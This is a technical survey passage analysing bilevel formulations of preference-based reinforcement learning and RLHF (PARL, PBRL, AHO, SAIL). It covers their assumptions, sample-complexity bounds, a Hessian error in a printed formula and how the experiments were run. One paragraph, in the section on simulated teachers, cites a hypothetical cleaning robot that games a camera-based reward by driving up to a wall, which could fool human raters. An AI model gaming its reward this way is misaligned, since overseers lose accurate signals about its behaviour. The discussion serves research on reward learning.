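Shen and colleagues describe A-PARL as requiring a strongly convex lower level, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe their lower level as non-convex. The eigenvalue condition supports the first description if it applies to all policy parameters. Eigenvalues vary continuously with $\theta$, so they cannot change sign without passing through zero. For the return, they are all negative at the optimum, so they would have to be negative everywhere, making the return strongly concave and its negative strongly convex. But a strongly concave function falls without limit if $\theta$ can take any value, which is impossible with bounded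 rewards. The assumptions can therefore hold only in a limited region around the optimum.

### What A-PARL proves

Under these assumptions, the average squared norm of the hypergradient over $T$ reward updates is of order $1/T$. One term in the bound depends on how far the initial loss is from its optimum. The other comes from using an imperfectly trained policy, whose squared distance from the optimum shrinks by a constant factor with each policy-gradient step.

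The second term falls as $1/T$ only if later reward updates use better-trained policies. Its form matches a schedule that takes $t$ policy steps before reward update $t$, which adds up to 5,050 policy steps for 100 reward updates. If every reward update used the same number of policy steps $K$, the policy error would leave a constant term in the bound.

Chakraborty and colleagues call their result a sample-complexity bound, but the theorem assumes exact values for all the gradients and second derivatives. The bound is therefore on the number of reward updates, not the number of trajectories or human comparisons. They say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to sampled estimates, but they leave this out to focus on how the reward and policy interact.

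### An error in the printed Hessian

The formula that the PARL paper prints for the policy Hessian leaves out a term. Let $g_h=\sum_{j\le h}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)$ be the sum of the score functions (the gradients of the log-probabilities) up to step $h$. The paper's policy gradient is the expectation of $\sum_h\gamma^h r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\,g_h$, which is correct. Both $g_h$ and the probabilities of the trajectories depend on $\theta$, so differentiating again gives two terms:

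$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big(\sum_{j\le h}\nabla^2_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)+g_h g_h^{\top}\Big)\Big].$$

The printed version has only the first term in the large brackets. It omits the outer product $g_hg_h^\top$, which comes from the change in the trajectories' probabilities.

The omission can reverse the sign of the second derivative. Suppose a policy chooses A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 0.25$ and B otherwise, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. The return is then $\sigma(\theta)$, whose second derivative is 0.094, but the printed formula gives −0.047. Adding 1 to both rewards doesn't change the true second derivative, but it changes the formula's result to −0.234.

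The implicit-differentiation formula is still correct with the true Hessian, but implementing A-PARL from the printed formula will produce the wrong hypergradient, even with unlimited samples.

The size of the Hessian is also an obstacle. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use lower-level networks with about 2.6 million parameters each. The Hessian of one such network has about 7 trillion entries, far too many to fit in the 11 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card.

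An algorithm can avoid storing this matrix by solving the linear system $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\,u=\nabla_\theta F$ for the vector $u$. Iterative solvers such as conjugate gradient need only products of the Hessian with vectors, which software can compute directly. But each reward update takes several products, and they are noisy when the algorithm estimates them from sampled trajectories.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

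Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives by letting the reward and the policy vary together and charging for any failure of the policy to be optimal. Their value penalty is the shortfall between the best possible return and the policy's return, the same quantity that appeared in the discussion of *REBEL*. With weight $\lambda$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\;F(\phi,\theta)+\lambda\big[V^*(\phi)-V(\phi,\theta)\big],\qquad V^*(\phi)=\max_{\theta'}V(\phi,\theta').$$

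The best return $V^*(\phi)$ seems to raise the original difficulty again, since the optimal policy changes with $\phi$. But at a maximum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the return. The derivative of $V^*$ therefore includes only the direct effect of $\phi$ on the rewards (economists know this as the envelope theorem). The penalty's gradient is a difference between two averages:

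$$\nabla_\phi\big[V^*(\phi)-V(\phi,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Each iteration of the PBRL algorithm first trains a separate policy until it is close to optimal for the current reward. The algorithm then estimates the penalty's gradient by comparing this policy's trajectories with those of the working policy $\pi_\theta$. Finally, it updates the reward and the working policy together.

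The data dependence now enters through the working policy's update. The gradient $\nabla_\theta F$ moves that policy towards producing pairs with a low loss, while the penalty moves the reward towards one under which the policy is optimal.

A finite $\lambda$ leaves some inconsistency between the two levels. In the two-response example, the exact bilevel solution has a reward gap of 1.08, while the penalised solution with $\lambda=1$ has a gap of 1.18. The optimal policy for that penalised reward would give the better response 76% of the time, but the working policy does so only 72% of the time. With $\lambda=10$, the gap is 1.09 and the two policies differ by half a percentage point.

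Shen and colleagues prove that solving the penalised problem solves a relaxed bilevel problem, in which the policy's return may fall short of the best by up to a tolerance $\delta$. The value penalty needs a weight of order $1/\delta$. They also propose a Bellman penalty, which needs a weight of only order $1/\sqrt\delta$, but its tolerance applies to a different measure of shortfall.

The Bellman penalty judges the policy's choice in each state as if all later choices were optimal. Let $Q^*_\phi(s,a)$ be the best return obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares the policy's average $Q^*_\phi$, including the entropy bonus for that one choice, with the best average any choice could achieve. With an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, this works out to

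$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi^*_\phi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*_\phi$ is the optimal policy and the average is over starting states. The return can be non-convex in the policy because early choices affect which later choices matter. The Bellman penalty removes that interaction, so it is strongly convex in the action probabilities. In a problem with only one decision, such as the two-response example, the two penalties are identical.

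The analysis covers finite sets of states and actions, where any state can be the starting state. Shen and colleagues prove that the return's shortfall from its maximum is at most a measure of the gradient multiplied by $1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s))$, where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. They use this weaker property instead of assuming that the return is concave or satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The guarantee weakens quickly in large problems. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 equally likely starting states, the multiplier is 100,000.

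PBRL needs on the order of $\lambda/\epsilon$ joint updates to reduce the average squared gradient of the penalised problem to $\epsilon$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the solution more accurate but requires smaller steps. Neither this result nor A-PARL's theorem gives the number of samples needed for the gradients.

### How many samples a penalty method needs

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, count the samples for a similar method that also covers continuous states and actions. They write the penalty weight as $1/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ now a small constant instead of the logistic function, and find the best working policy for each reward before updating the reward. If $\theta_\sigma$ denotes that policy, the gradient is

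$$\nabla_\phi F(\phi,\theta_\sigma)+\frac{\nabla_\phi V(\phi,\theta^*)-\nabla_\phi V(\phi,\theta_\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

One policy maximises $V$, and the other maximises $V-\sigma F$. The fraction is in effect a finite difference. It measures how far the policy moves when its objective changes slightly in the leader's favour, and as $\sigma$ goes to zero it approaches the inverse-Hessian term of A-PARL. (The printed algorithm has a minus sign in front of the fraction, which contradicts the paper's own derivation.)

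With $\sigma=0.1$ in the two-response example, the first policy gives the better response 88.1% of the time and the second 87.6%. The difference is 0.0053 before rounding, so dividing by 0.1 gives 0.053, close to the exact value of 0.052.

Measuring such a small difference accurately takes many samples. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the difference has a standard error of about 0.015. Dividing by 0.1 raises this to 0.15, almost three times the quantity we want to estimate. A larger $\sigma$ would reduce the noise but generally increase the bias.

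This trade-off determines the sample complexity. The squared error from the approximation is of order $\sigma^2$, and the sampling error is of order $1/(\sigma^2n)$ for $n$ samples. To reduce both to $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs $\sigma^2$ of order $\epsilon$ and $n$ of order $\epsilon^{-2}$. With $\epsilon^{-1}$ reward updates, the total is $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

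The proof assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for $V-\sigma F$ at every sufficiently small $\sigma$. This is harder to justify than assuming the condition for the return alone, because the combined objective includes the preference loss. The limited accuracy of the network that estimates the policy's future returns also introduces an error that more samples can't remove.

### Differentiating a Boltzmann policy

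Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use the entropy bonus to obtain the policy's derivative directly. With finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy is a Boltzmann distribution:

$$\pi^*_\phi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*_\phi(s,a)-V^*_\phi(s)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad V^*_\phi(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*_\phi(s,a)/\beta}.$$

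Here $V^*_\phi(s)$ is the best return from state $s$, including later entropy bonuses. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*_\phi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi Q^*_\phi(s,a)-\nabla_\phi V^*_\phi(s)\Big).$$

The envelope theorem applies again, so the derivative of the best return needs no derivative of the policy. It is simply the sum of the reward's gradients along the way:

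$$\nabla_\phi Q^*_\phi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h\ge0}\gamma^h\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi^*_\phi\Big].$$

The derivative of $V^*_\phi(s)$ is the same sum, except that the policy also chooses the first action. An ordinary value-estimation algorithm can therefore compute both derivatives by using $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ in place of the reward.

For example, suppose action A gives no reward now and a reward of $x$ at the next step, while B gives no reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=1$ and $x=1$, the policy chooses A 71% of the time. The accumulated reward gradient is 0.9 after A, 0 after B, and 0.64 on average under the policy. The log-probability of A therefore rises by $0.9-0.64=0.26$ per unit of $x$.

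Substituting into the two-term gradient from PARL gives the hypergradient

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi\big]+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\phi\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_h\big(\nabla_\phi Q^*_\phi(s^i_h,a^i_h)-\nabla_\phi V^*_\phi(s^i_h)\big)\Big].$$

In the two-response example, the difference in the inner brackets is 0.12 for the better response and −0.88 for the worse one. Averaging the loss times these values over pairs again gives 0.052. With only one decision and a uniform reference policy, the formula is the same as the KL-penalised derivative in the section on the bilevel formulation. (For language models, that closed form also makes it possible to write the reward in terms of the policy and drop the separate reward model.)

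This approach makes no assumption about the Hessian of the return. $V^*_\phi$ solves a recursive equation in which the discount factor shrinks any error at each step, and this property alone guarantees that $V^*_\phi$ is differentiable. Yang and colleagues assume only that the rewards and losses are bounded and smooth.

When the environment's transition probabilities are known, the algorithm can start each policy calculation from the previous solution. A fixed number of inner steps per calculation is then enough, and the squared gradient norm falls to $\epsilon$ after on the order of $1/\epsilon$ reward updates. The sample-based version takes about $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ updates and $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples, and it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action.

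### Extending the formula to neural networks

The Boltzmann formula applies when the policy can take any form, but a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent the optimal policy. The best return the network can achieve then includes an extra KL term, and the derivative of that return no longer satisfies a simple recursion.

Saxena and colleagues' algorithm, approximate hypergradient optimization (AHO), keeps the accumulated reward gradients anyway, and they bound the resulting error. The error depends on how far the network's best policy is from the corresponding Boltzmann policy, both in its log-probabilities and in how those log-probabilities change with the reward. If the network can represent every Boltzmann policy, the error disappears.

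For each reward model, AHO first trains the policy with policy-gradient steps. It then fits two more networks with a method like Q-learning, using $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ as the reward. One predicts the accumulated gradient from a state and action, and the other from a state alone. AHO replaces the difference in the inner brackets of the hypergradient with the difference between these predictions, then updates the reward model.

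This avoids the Hessian, but each accumulated gradient still has one component per reward parameter, and each reward network in Saxena and colleagues' experiments has about 130,000 parameters. A value network with that many outputs is large, though much smaller than a matrix with 7 trillion entries.

AHO doesn't divide by a small $\sigma$, so it avoids the trade-off that increases the number of samples needed in the analysis of Gaur and colleagues. It needs $\epsilon^{-1}$ reward updates with batches of order $\epsilon^{-1}$, for a total of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. Extra samples can't lower the squared gradient below a level set by the limits of the policy and value networks.

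Saxena and colleagues say they remove the Polyak-Łojasiewicz assumption on the upper-level objective and the need for a unique lower-level optimum. They still assume that the return satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. They also assume that the Hessian is invertible at the optimum the algorithm selects, so that this optimum moves smoothly as the reward changes. The algorithm never calculates the Hessian, but the proof depends on it.

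### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, $\epsilon$ is the target for the average squared gradient norm. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main conditions on the lower level | Derivatives | Reward updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PARL | Unique optimum, Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, Hessian eigenvalues away from zero | First and second, all exact | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | No bound |
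| PBRL (Shen and colleagues) | Finite states and actions, with an entropy bonus to ensure a unique optimum | First | $\lambda\epsilon^{-1}$ | No bound |
| Gaur and colleagues | Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the return combined with the upper-level loss | First | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
| Yang and colleagues, exact gradients | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | First | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | No bound |
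| Yang and colleagues, sampled gradients | As above, plus a simulator that can start anywhere | First | $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ |
| AHO | Entropy bonus, Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the return, invertible Hessian at the selected optimum | First | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

Halving the gradient norm means dividing $\epsilon$ by 4, which by these rates takes 16 times as many samples with AHO, 64 times as many with the method of Gaur and colleagues, and 128 times as many with the sampled method of Yang and colleagues. This compares only how the number of samples grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. A method with a worse rate could still need fewer samples if its constants are smaller, and the assumptions differ between methods.

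These sample counts measure steps or trajectories in the environment, most of which the algorithms use to train policies and estimate values. Only the upper-level loss uses human comparisons, so the rates don't measure how much labelling a developer would have to pay for.

### Policies with constraints

Some applications also require the policy to satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on a learned safety cost. A small change in the reward can make a constraint start or stop binding, and the optimal policy may change abruptly. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* avoids differentiating the optimal policy by having the leader minimise the expected loss of the policy that a specified training algorithm returns. That policy may be only approximately optimal and may slightly violate the constraint.

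To get a gradient, the method replaces each reward and cost in training with a random value that has the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 otherwise. The leader's parameters then affect training only through these probabilities. The score-function method used for ordinary policy gradients can therefore compute the leader's gradient without differentiating the training steps.

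The method requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a positive margin, but it doesn't need an inverse Hessian or a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Its sample bound is of order $\epsilon^{-8}$ when both levels have the same error target, so halving that target multiplies the bound by 256.

### What a stationary point guarantees

All of these theorems concern stationary points, where the gradient is zero. They bound the average squared gradient norm over the updates, so at least one of the reward models along the way must satisfy the bound, though not necessarily the last one. A stationary point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, and a small gradient can mean only that the loss is nearly flat.

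In the two-response example, gradient descent can move away from the minimum even with exact hypergradients. The bilevel loss has its minimum at a reward gap of 1.08 and a maximum near −1.79. If the initial reward model has a gap of −2, gradient descent makes the gap more and more negative.

When the gap reaches −10, the policy gives the worse response more than 99.99% of the time. Nearly every pair then contains two identical responses, so the loss is close to 0.693 and the hypergradient is only about 0.0007. The algorithm has almost reached a stationary point as the theorems define it, but its reward model ranks the worse response higher. Repeated refitting would still recover the true gap of 2 from this starting point.

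An experiment by Yang and colleagues also shows that a bilevel algorithm can learn a reward model that predicts preferences poorly. On the Atari game BeamRider, their reward model predicted the true preferences about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with about 85% for the reward model from the alternating method of Christiano and colleagues. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the second term of the hypergradient, which they interpret as a search for rewards that lead to better policies. Their policy did score higher in the game, but the upper-level objective measures only prediction loss, so the higher score is not evidence that the algorithm came close to minimising that loss.

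## What did experiments on simulated control tasks find?

Four sets of experiments, three on simulated robots and one on Atari games, tested methods based on the bilevel formulation. These methods usually earned more true reward than the methods they were compared with. But no experiment removed only the data-dependence term, so the results do not show that this term caused the gains. Simulated teachers answered all the queries, so the experiments also do not show how the methods work with human labels.

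### The tasks and the results

The robot experiments use two public collections of tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, Walker is a two-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, and Cheetah is a running robot that earns more reward the faster it goes, up to a limit. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens doors and presses buttons whose positions vary.

Two of the comparison methods build on the loop of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, lets the policy explore before it has any reward. It recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old trajectories. SURF, which Park and colleagues published in 2022, assigns artificial labels to unlabelled pairs and creates altered copies of labelled ones.

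| Experiment | Tasks | Labelled comparisons | Runs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, A-PARL | Walker, DoorOpen, ButtonPress | Not stated | 5 | PEBBLE, with and without SURF |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, *REBEL* | Walker and Cheetah | Not stated | 3 | PEBBLE, with and without SURF |
| Shen and colleagues, PBRL | Seaquest, BeamRider, MsPacman | 576 at first, then 16 per round of reward training | Not stated | Method of Christiano and colleagues |
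| Saxena and colleagues, AHO | Walker and Cheetah | 500 | 5 | Method of Gaur and colleagues |

In the PARL experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues found that A-PARL came close to the return of a policy trained on the true reward, and did so sooner than either baseline. They report using up to 63% fewer samples, but they don't say which task this figure comes from or what return counts as solving it, and a different threshold would give a different saving. The samples are probably environment steps, because they don't count comparisons. If so, the 63% doesn't measure any saving in labels.

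After 500,000 steps of training on the door task, the A-PARL policy opened the door, while the PEBBLE policy got stuck.

The result against SURF depends partly on how the researchers set up SURF. They limited its artificial labels and altered copies because A-PARL uses neither, and they acknowledge that more of both could improve SURF significantly. A developer who only wanted the best policy would have no reason to impose this limit.

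*REBEL* reports the highest return of the three methods on the Walker and Cheetah tasks, but gives no percentage. In Shen and colleagues' Atari experiments, PBRL and the method of Christiano and colleagues ended with similar scores on Seaquest, although PBRL trained more stably. On BeamRider and MsPacman, PBRL scored higher and became comparable to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true game score.

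Saxena and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps, and AHO earned more reward than Gaur and colleagues' method on both robots. They interpret this as support for AHO's better sample complexity. But sample complexity here is the number of samples an algorithm needs to make the hypergradient small, which a curve of episode rewards doesn't measure.

All four comparisons use true return, which developers care about but which is not PARL's upper-level objective. Yang and colleagues' BeamRider experiment showed that a policy can earn a high return even when its reward model predicts preferences badly.

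### How much of the hypergradient the programs used

The algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues analyse requires inverting the Hessian of the policy's return at every reward update. Their robot policies were neural networks with up to 1,024 units per layer, and inverting the Hessian of a million-parameter network takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. *REBEL*, which shares three authors with PARL, describes computing the inverse Hessian as computationally infeasible for such robots.

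PARL's appendix briefly explains that the program instead used software such as TorchOpt, which can differentiate through the steps of a training run, and "first-order approximate algorithms". The appendix doesn't name these algorithms or specify which runs used them.

The choice of approximation matters because first-order methods differ in whether they keep the data-dependence term. Penalty methods keep it, but a common shortcut from meta-learning research sets all second derivatives to zero. In A-PARL's formula, this would make the mixed derivative zero. The policy would then appear not to respond to the reward, and the data-dependence term would vanish, leaving the update of iterative RLHF.

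The experiments also trained the policies with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the return. PARL's lower level has no such bonus, so the experiments solved a different problem from the one in the theorem.

Saxena and colleagues left A-PARL out of their comparison because computing its Hessian takes too much work, even with approximate solvers. This objection applies to the algorithm as printed, but the version used in PARL's experiments avoided at least some of these calculations. Including that version would have been a useful independent test.

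AHO has no Hessian to approximate, but its data-dependence term had little weight in the experiments because the program divided it by a temperature of 100. In the theory, the same temperature sets the strength of the entropy bonus in policy training. A policy trained with such a large bonus would be almost random, since an action that raised the return by 10 would be only about 10% more likely than the alternative.

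Saxena and colleagues list the temperature of 100 among the settings specific to AHO, which suggests that the policy trained with a different temperature. If that temperature was 0.1, the initial value in PARL's experiments, the exact formula would multiply the data-dependence term by 10 instead of 0.01. The term would then have had a thousandth of its correct weight in AHO. Each round of reward training could also stop early once the reward model predicted 97% of the labels correctly, a test that doesn't include the data-dependence term.

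PBRL's policy update combines the learned return with the upper-level loss. Shen and colleagues gave this loss an initial coefficient of 0.001 and reduced it during training. The initial value corresponds to a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 1,000, because dividing the penalised objective by $\lambda$ gives the upper-level loss a coefficient of $1/\lambda$. They found learning "very sensitive" to the coefficient and generally chose it so that the upper-level loss converged stably. The method of Christiano and colleagues has no such coefficient, so PBRL had an extra setting to tune.

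### What the comparisons isolate

A direct test of the data-dependence term would run the same program once with the term and once with it set to zero. Both runs would use the same networks, number and timing of labels, rule for selecting pairs, and number of reward and policy updates. Any consistent difference in return over enough seeds would then come from the term.

The PARL comparison partly meets this standard. A-PARL and its baselines shared hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the optimiser. But Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how many comparisons each method received, when it received them, how the pairs were selected or how many reward updates were made. Both A-PARL and PEBBLE collect new comparisons as the policy trains, but a method that collects them more often, or from more recent behaviour, could learn faster without any extra gradient term.

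The Atari experiment comes closest to an ablation of the upper-level loss, because if that loss had a coefficient of zero, PBRL's policy would maximise the learned reward, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. Shen and colleagues used the same policy-gradient algorithm, A2C, for both methods and gave both a small number of labelled pairs, but they don't confirm that the labelling schedules matched or say how many seeds they used. Reinforcement learning scores often vary widely between seeds, so a difference on two games could be partly due to chance. The similar final scores on Seaquest suggest that the upper-level loss made little difference there, apart from its effect on stability.

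*REBEL* tests a different change, a regulariser based on the current policy's learned return. Chakraborty and colleagues credit this regulariser with the gain over PEBBLE. Even if they are right, the gain is not evidence for PARL's data-dependence term, which has a different gradient. The paper lists sensitivity to hyperparameters as a possible limitation but doesn't show how the results change with the regulariser's weight.

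Saxena and colleagues compared AHO with the method of Gaur and colleagues. Both methods estimate the full hypergradient, so both include the data-dependence term. The shared settings were identical, which makes this a fairly clean comparison of two ways to estimate the hypergradient. But it didn't include an alternating method such as PEBBLE, so it doesn't show whether either method improves on iterative RLHF.

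### Fresh comparisons and stored ones

PARL's objective uses comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but practical programs reuse old labels to save effort. Shen and colleagues kept the latest 3,000 pairs. They started with 576 and added 16 per round of reward training, so they took 152 rounds to reach 3,000. Until then, the reward model trained on every comparison collected since the start.

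The AHO experiment also had to reuse old comparisons. The program collected new labels every 20,000 steps, so spreading 500 comparisons evenly over the run would give about 20 new pairs each time. Reward training used batches of 128 pairs for up to 200 updates per round, so after the first few rounds, most of each batch would come from earlier policies.

Old pairs don't harm the fitting term when the reward model is well specified, but they can badly distort the data-dependence term. The formula for that term relies on $\nabla_\phi\log\pi$ averaging to zero over the current policy's responses. Older data contains too many responses that the current policy avoids, so the average over it is no longer zero.

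We can see the size of this error in the two-response example, with $\beta=1$ and the learned gap at its true value of 2. On pairs from the current policy, the data-dependence term is 0.052, so gradient descent lowers the gap slightly. If the program instead averaged the same expression over stored pairs from the reference policy, which gives each response half the time, the result would be −0.40. Descent would then raise the gap, and the gradient would be almost eight times as large in magnitude.

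One could correct the error by weighting each stored pair by how much more or less likely it has become under the current policy. These weights are products over all the actions in a trajectory, so they become very noisy for long clips. Saxena and colleagues use 50-step clips and don't describe any such weighting.

An experiment would need four versions of the same program to separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of the gradient term, using fresh or stored pairs, each with and without the term. If fresh pairs helped equally with and without the term, a developer could get that benefit by collecting comparisons more often, without computing a hypergradient.

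### What simulated teachers leave out

All four experiments used labels from a simulated teacher rather than from humans. Chakraborty and colleagues say that human preferences would have been ideal but are hard to obtain. A simulated teacher is cheap and repeatable, and because its labels are based on a known reward, the researchers can measure exactly how well the policy performs on that reward.

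The teachers in the Atari and AHO experiments always preferred the clip with the higher true return. This removes most of the label noise that biases PARL's objective, because their choice is certain unless two clips earn the same return. If a reward model ranks all the clips correctly, scaling up its rewards brings the loss towards zero. Tests with such a teacher therefore can't reveal that bias.

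The teachers in PARL and *REBEL* were less reliable. PARL's appendix gives a formula for their choices:

$$P(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)=\sigma\Big(b\sum_{t=1}^{H}g^{\,H-t}\big[r^*(s^0_t,a^0_t)-r^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big]\Big).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward. The teacher chooses between clips at random when $b=0$, and its probability of picking the higher-scoring one approaches 1 as $b$ grows. When $g$ is below 1, the teacher weights later steps more heavily. With $g=0.9$, the first step of a 50-step clip counts 0.6% as much as the last. Both papers say that their teachers also made mistakes, but neither gives the error rate or the values of $b$ and $g$.

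A teacher with $g$ below 1 creates some misspecification, since PARL's reward model sums the rewards of all steps with equal weight. Otherwise, these tasks are close to the well-specified case, because one reward function determines every answer and the reward model is a large network that can probably approximate it well. The term has the best chance of helping when people's preferences don't fit the reward model, and these tasks are a weak test of that situation.

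People also judge a policy by what they can see. *REBEL* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and that might learn to drive up close to a wall. A person watching through the same camera could be fooled too. A simulated teacher reads the true reward directly from the simulator, so a policy can't get better labels by only appearing to do well. These experiments therefore can't show whether a method that steers the policy towards easily predicted choices would make this problem better or worse when people provide the labels.

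A test with people would be feasible at the scale of the AHO experiment. Two methods, two robots and five seeds make 20 runs, which need 10,000 comparisons at 500 per run. At the three to five seconds per query that Christiano and colleagues reported for contractors, the labeling would take about 8 to 14 hours.

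## How does the problem become a single loss for language models?

With a KL penalty, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Ding and colleagues use this to write the bilevel problem in terms of the policy alone, which leaves one loss and one network to train. Their method, SAIL, applies the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the current policy's own responses. SAIL usually beat ordinary DPO in their experiments, but they don't show whether the gain came from fresh responses or from SAIL's extra gradient terms.

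### From two networks to one

The first section gave a formula for the optimal policy under a reward $r$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ therefore implies a reward gap between two responses:

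$$g_\theta(y,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

In the first section's example, the reference policy gave A 10% of the time and the trained policy gave it 45%, with $\beta=1$. The log-ratios are 1.51 for A and −0.49 for B, so the implied gap is 2, the same gap that produced the trained policy.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to skip the reward model. For a comparison in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

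$$\ell_\theta(y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the implied gap in place of a learned one. DPO averages it over a fixed dataset, and minimising it trains the policy directly, without reinforcement learning.

Ding and colleagues make the same substitution in the bilevel problem. The lower-level constraint then holds automatically, because every policy is optimal for the reward it implies. Only the upper level remains:

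$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;\text{label}}\big[\ell_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big].$$

The only difference from DPO is that the pairs come from $\pi_\theta$ instead of a fixed dataset.

The substitution limits SAIL to rewards that the language model can express through its own probabilities, whereas PARL can use any reward network. The substitution also keeps the objective's bias, so in the two-response example the loss is still lowest at a gap of 1.08 when the true gap is 2.

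### What each part of the gradient does

As in PARL, the gradient has two terms. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta\big]}_{\text{DPO term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta\,(s_w+s_l)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

For a single pair, the gradient in the DPO term is

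$$\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta=-\beta\,\sigma(-g_\theta)\,(s_w-s_l).$$

A step against the gradient makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The factor $\sigma(-g_\theta)$ makes the step larger when the implied rewards rank the two responses incorrectly.

The sampling term is PARL's data-dependence term in a form that takes much less computation. It needs only the gradients of log-probabilities that DPO already uses, without a Hessian or a second policy. In the two-response example with a gap of 2, the DPO term is zero and the sampling term is 0.052, the same as the exact hypergradient.

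However, the sampling term can be noisy. When training starts from the reference policy, every pair has a loss of 0.693, so the term averages to zero. But it multiplies each sampled pair's log-probability gradients by 0.693, compared with 0.05 in the DPO term if $\beta=0.1$. Subtracting the average loss would remove this noise at the start without changing the expected gradient. Ding and colleagues instead multiply the added terms by a coefficient, usually 0.2 or 0.3.

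### When the model labels its own pairs

Fresh responses need fresh labels, which are expensive. Ding and colleagues therefore also let the policy label pairs according to its own implied rewards. If $p_\theta=\sigma(g_\theta)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response, the label comes from the mixture

$$q_\theta=\lambda\,p_\theta+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{off}},$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the preference probability estimated from the original dataset. The labels now depend on $\theta$ as well, which adds a third term to the gradient:

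$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{label}\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta\big].$$

This term opposes the DPO update, most strongly for labels to which the model gave a low probability.

Suppose that all the labels come from the model. They then match its predictions on average, so the DPO term averages to zero and the labels teach the model nothing about people's preferences. The expected loss on a pair is the entropy of the model's own prediction,

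$$-p_\theta\log p_\theta-(1-p_\theta)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

This loss is highest at $p_\theta=0.5$ and approaches zero as the model becomes certain of either answer. A model has the same loss, 0.325, whether it is 90% sure of the better response or 90% sure of the worse one. Training therefore strengthens whatever preference the model already has. For instance, if its implied reward slightly favours long answers, self-labelling will strengthen that preference.

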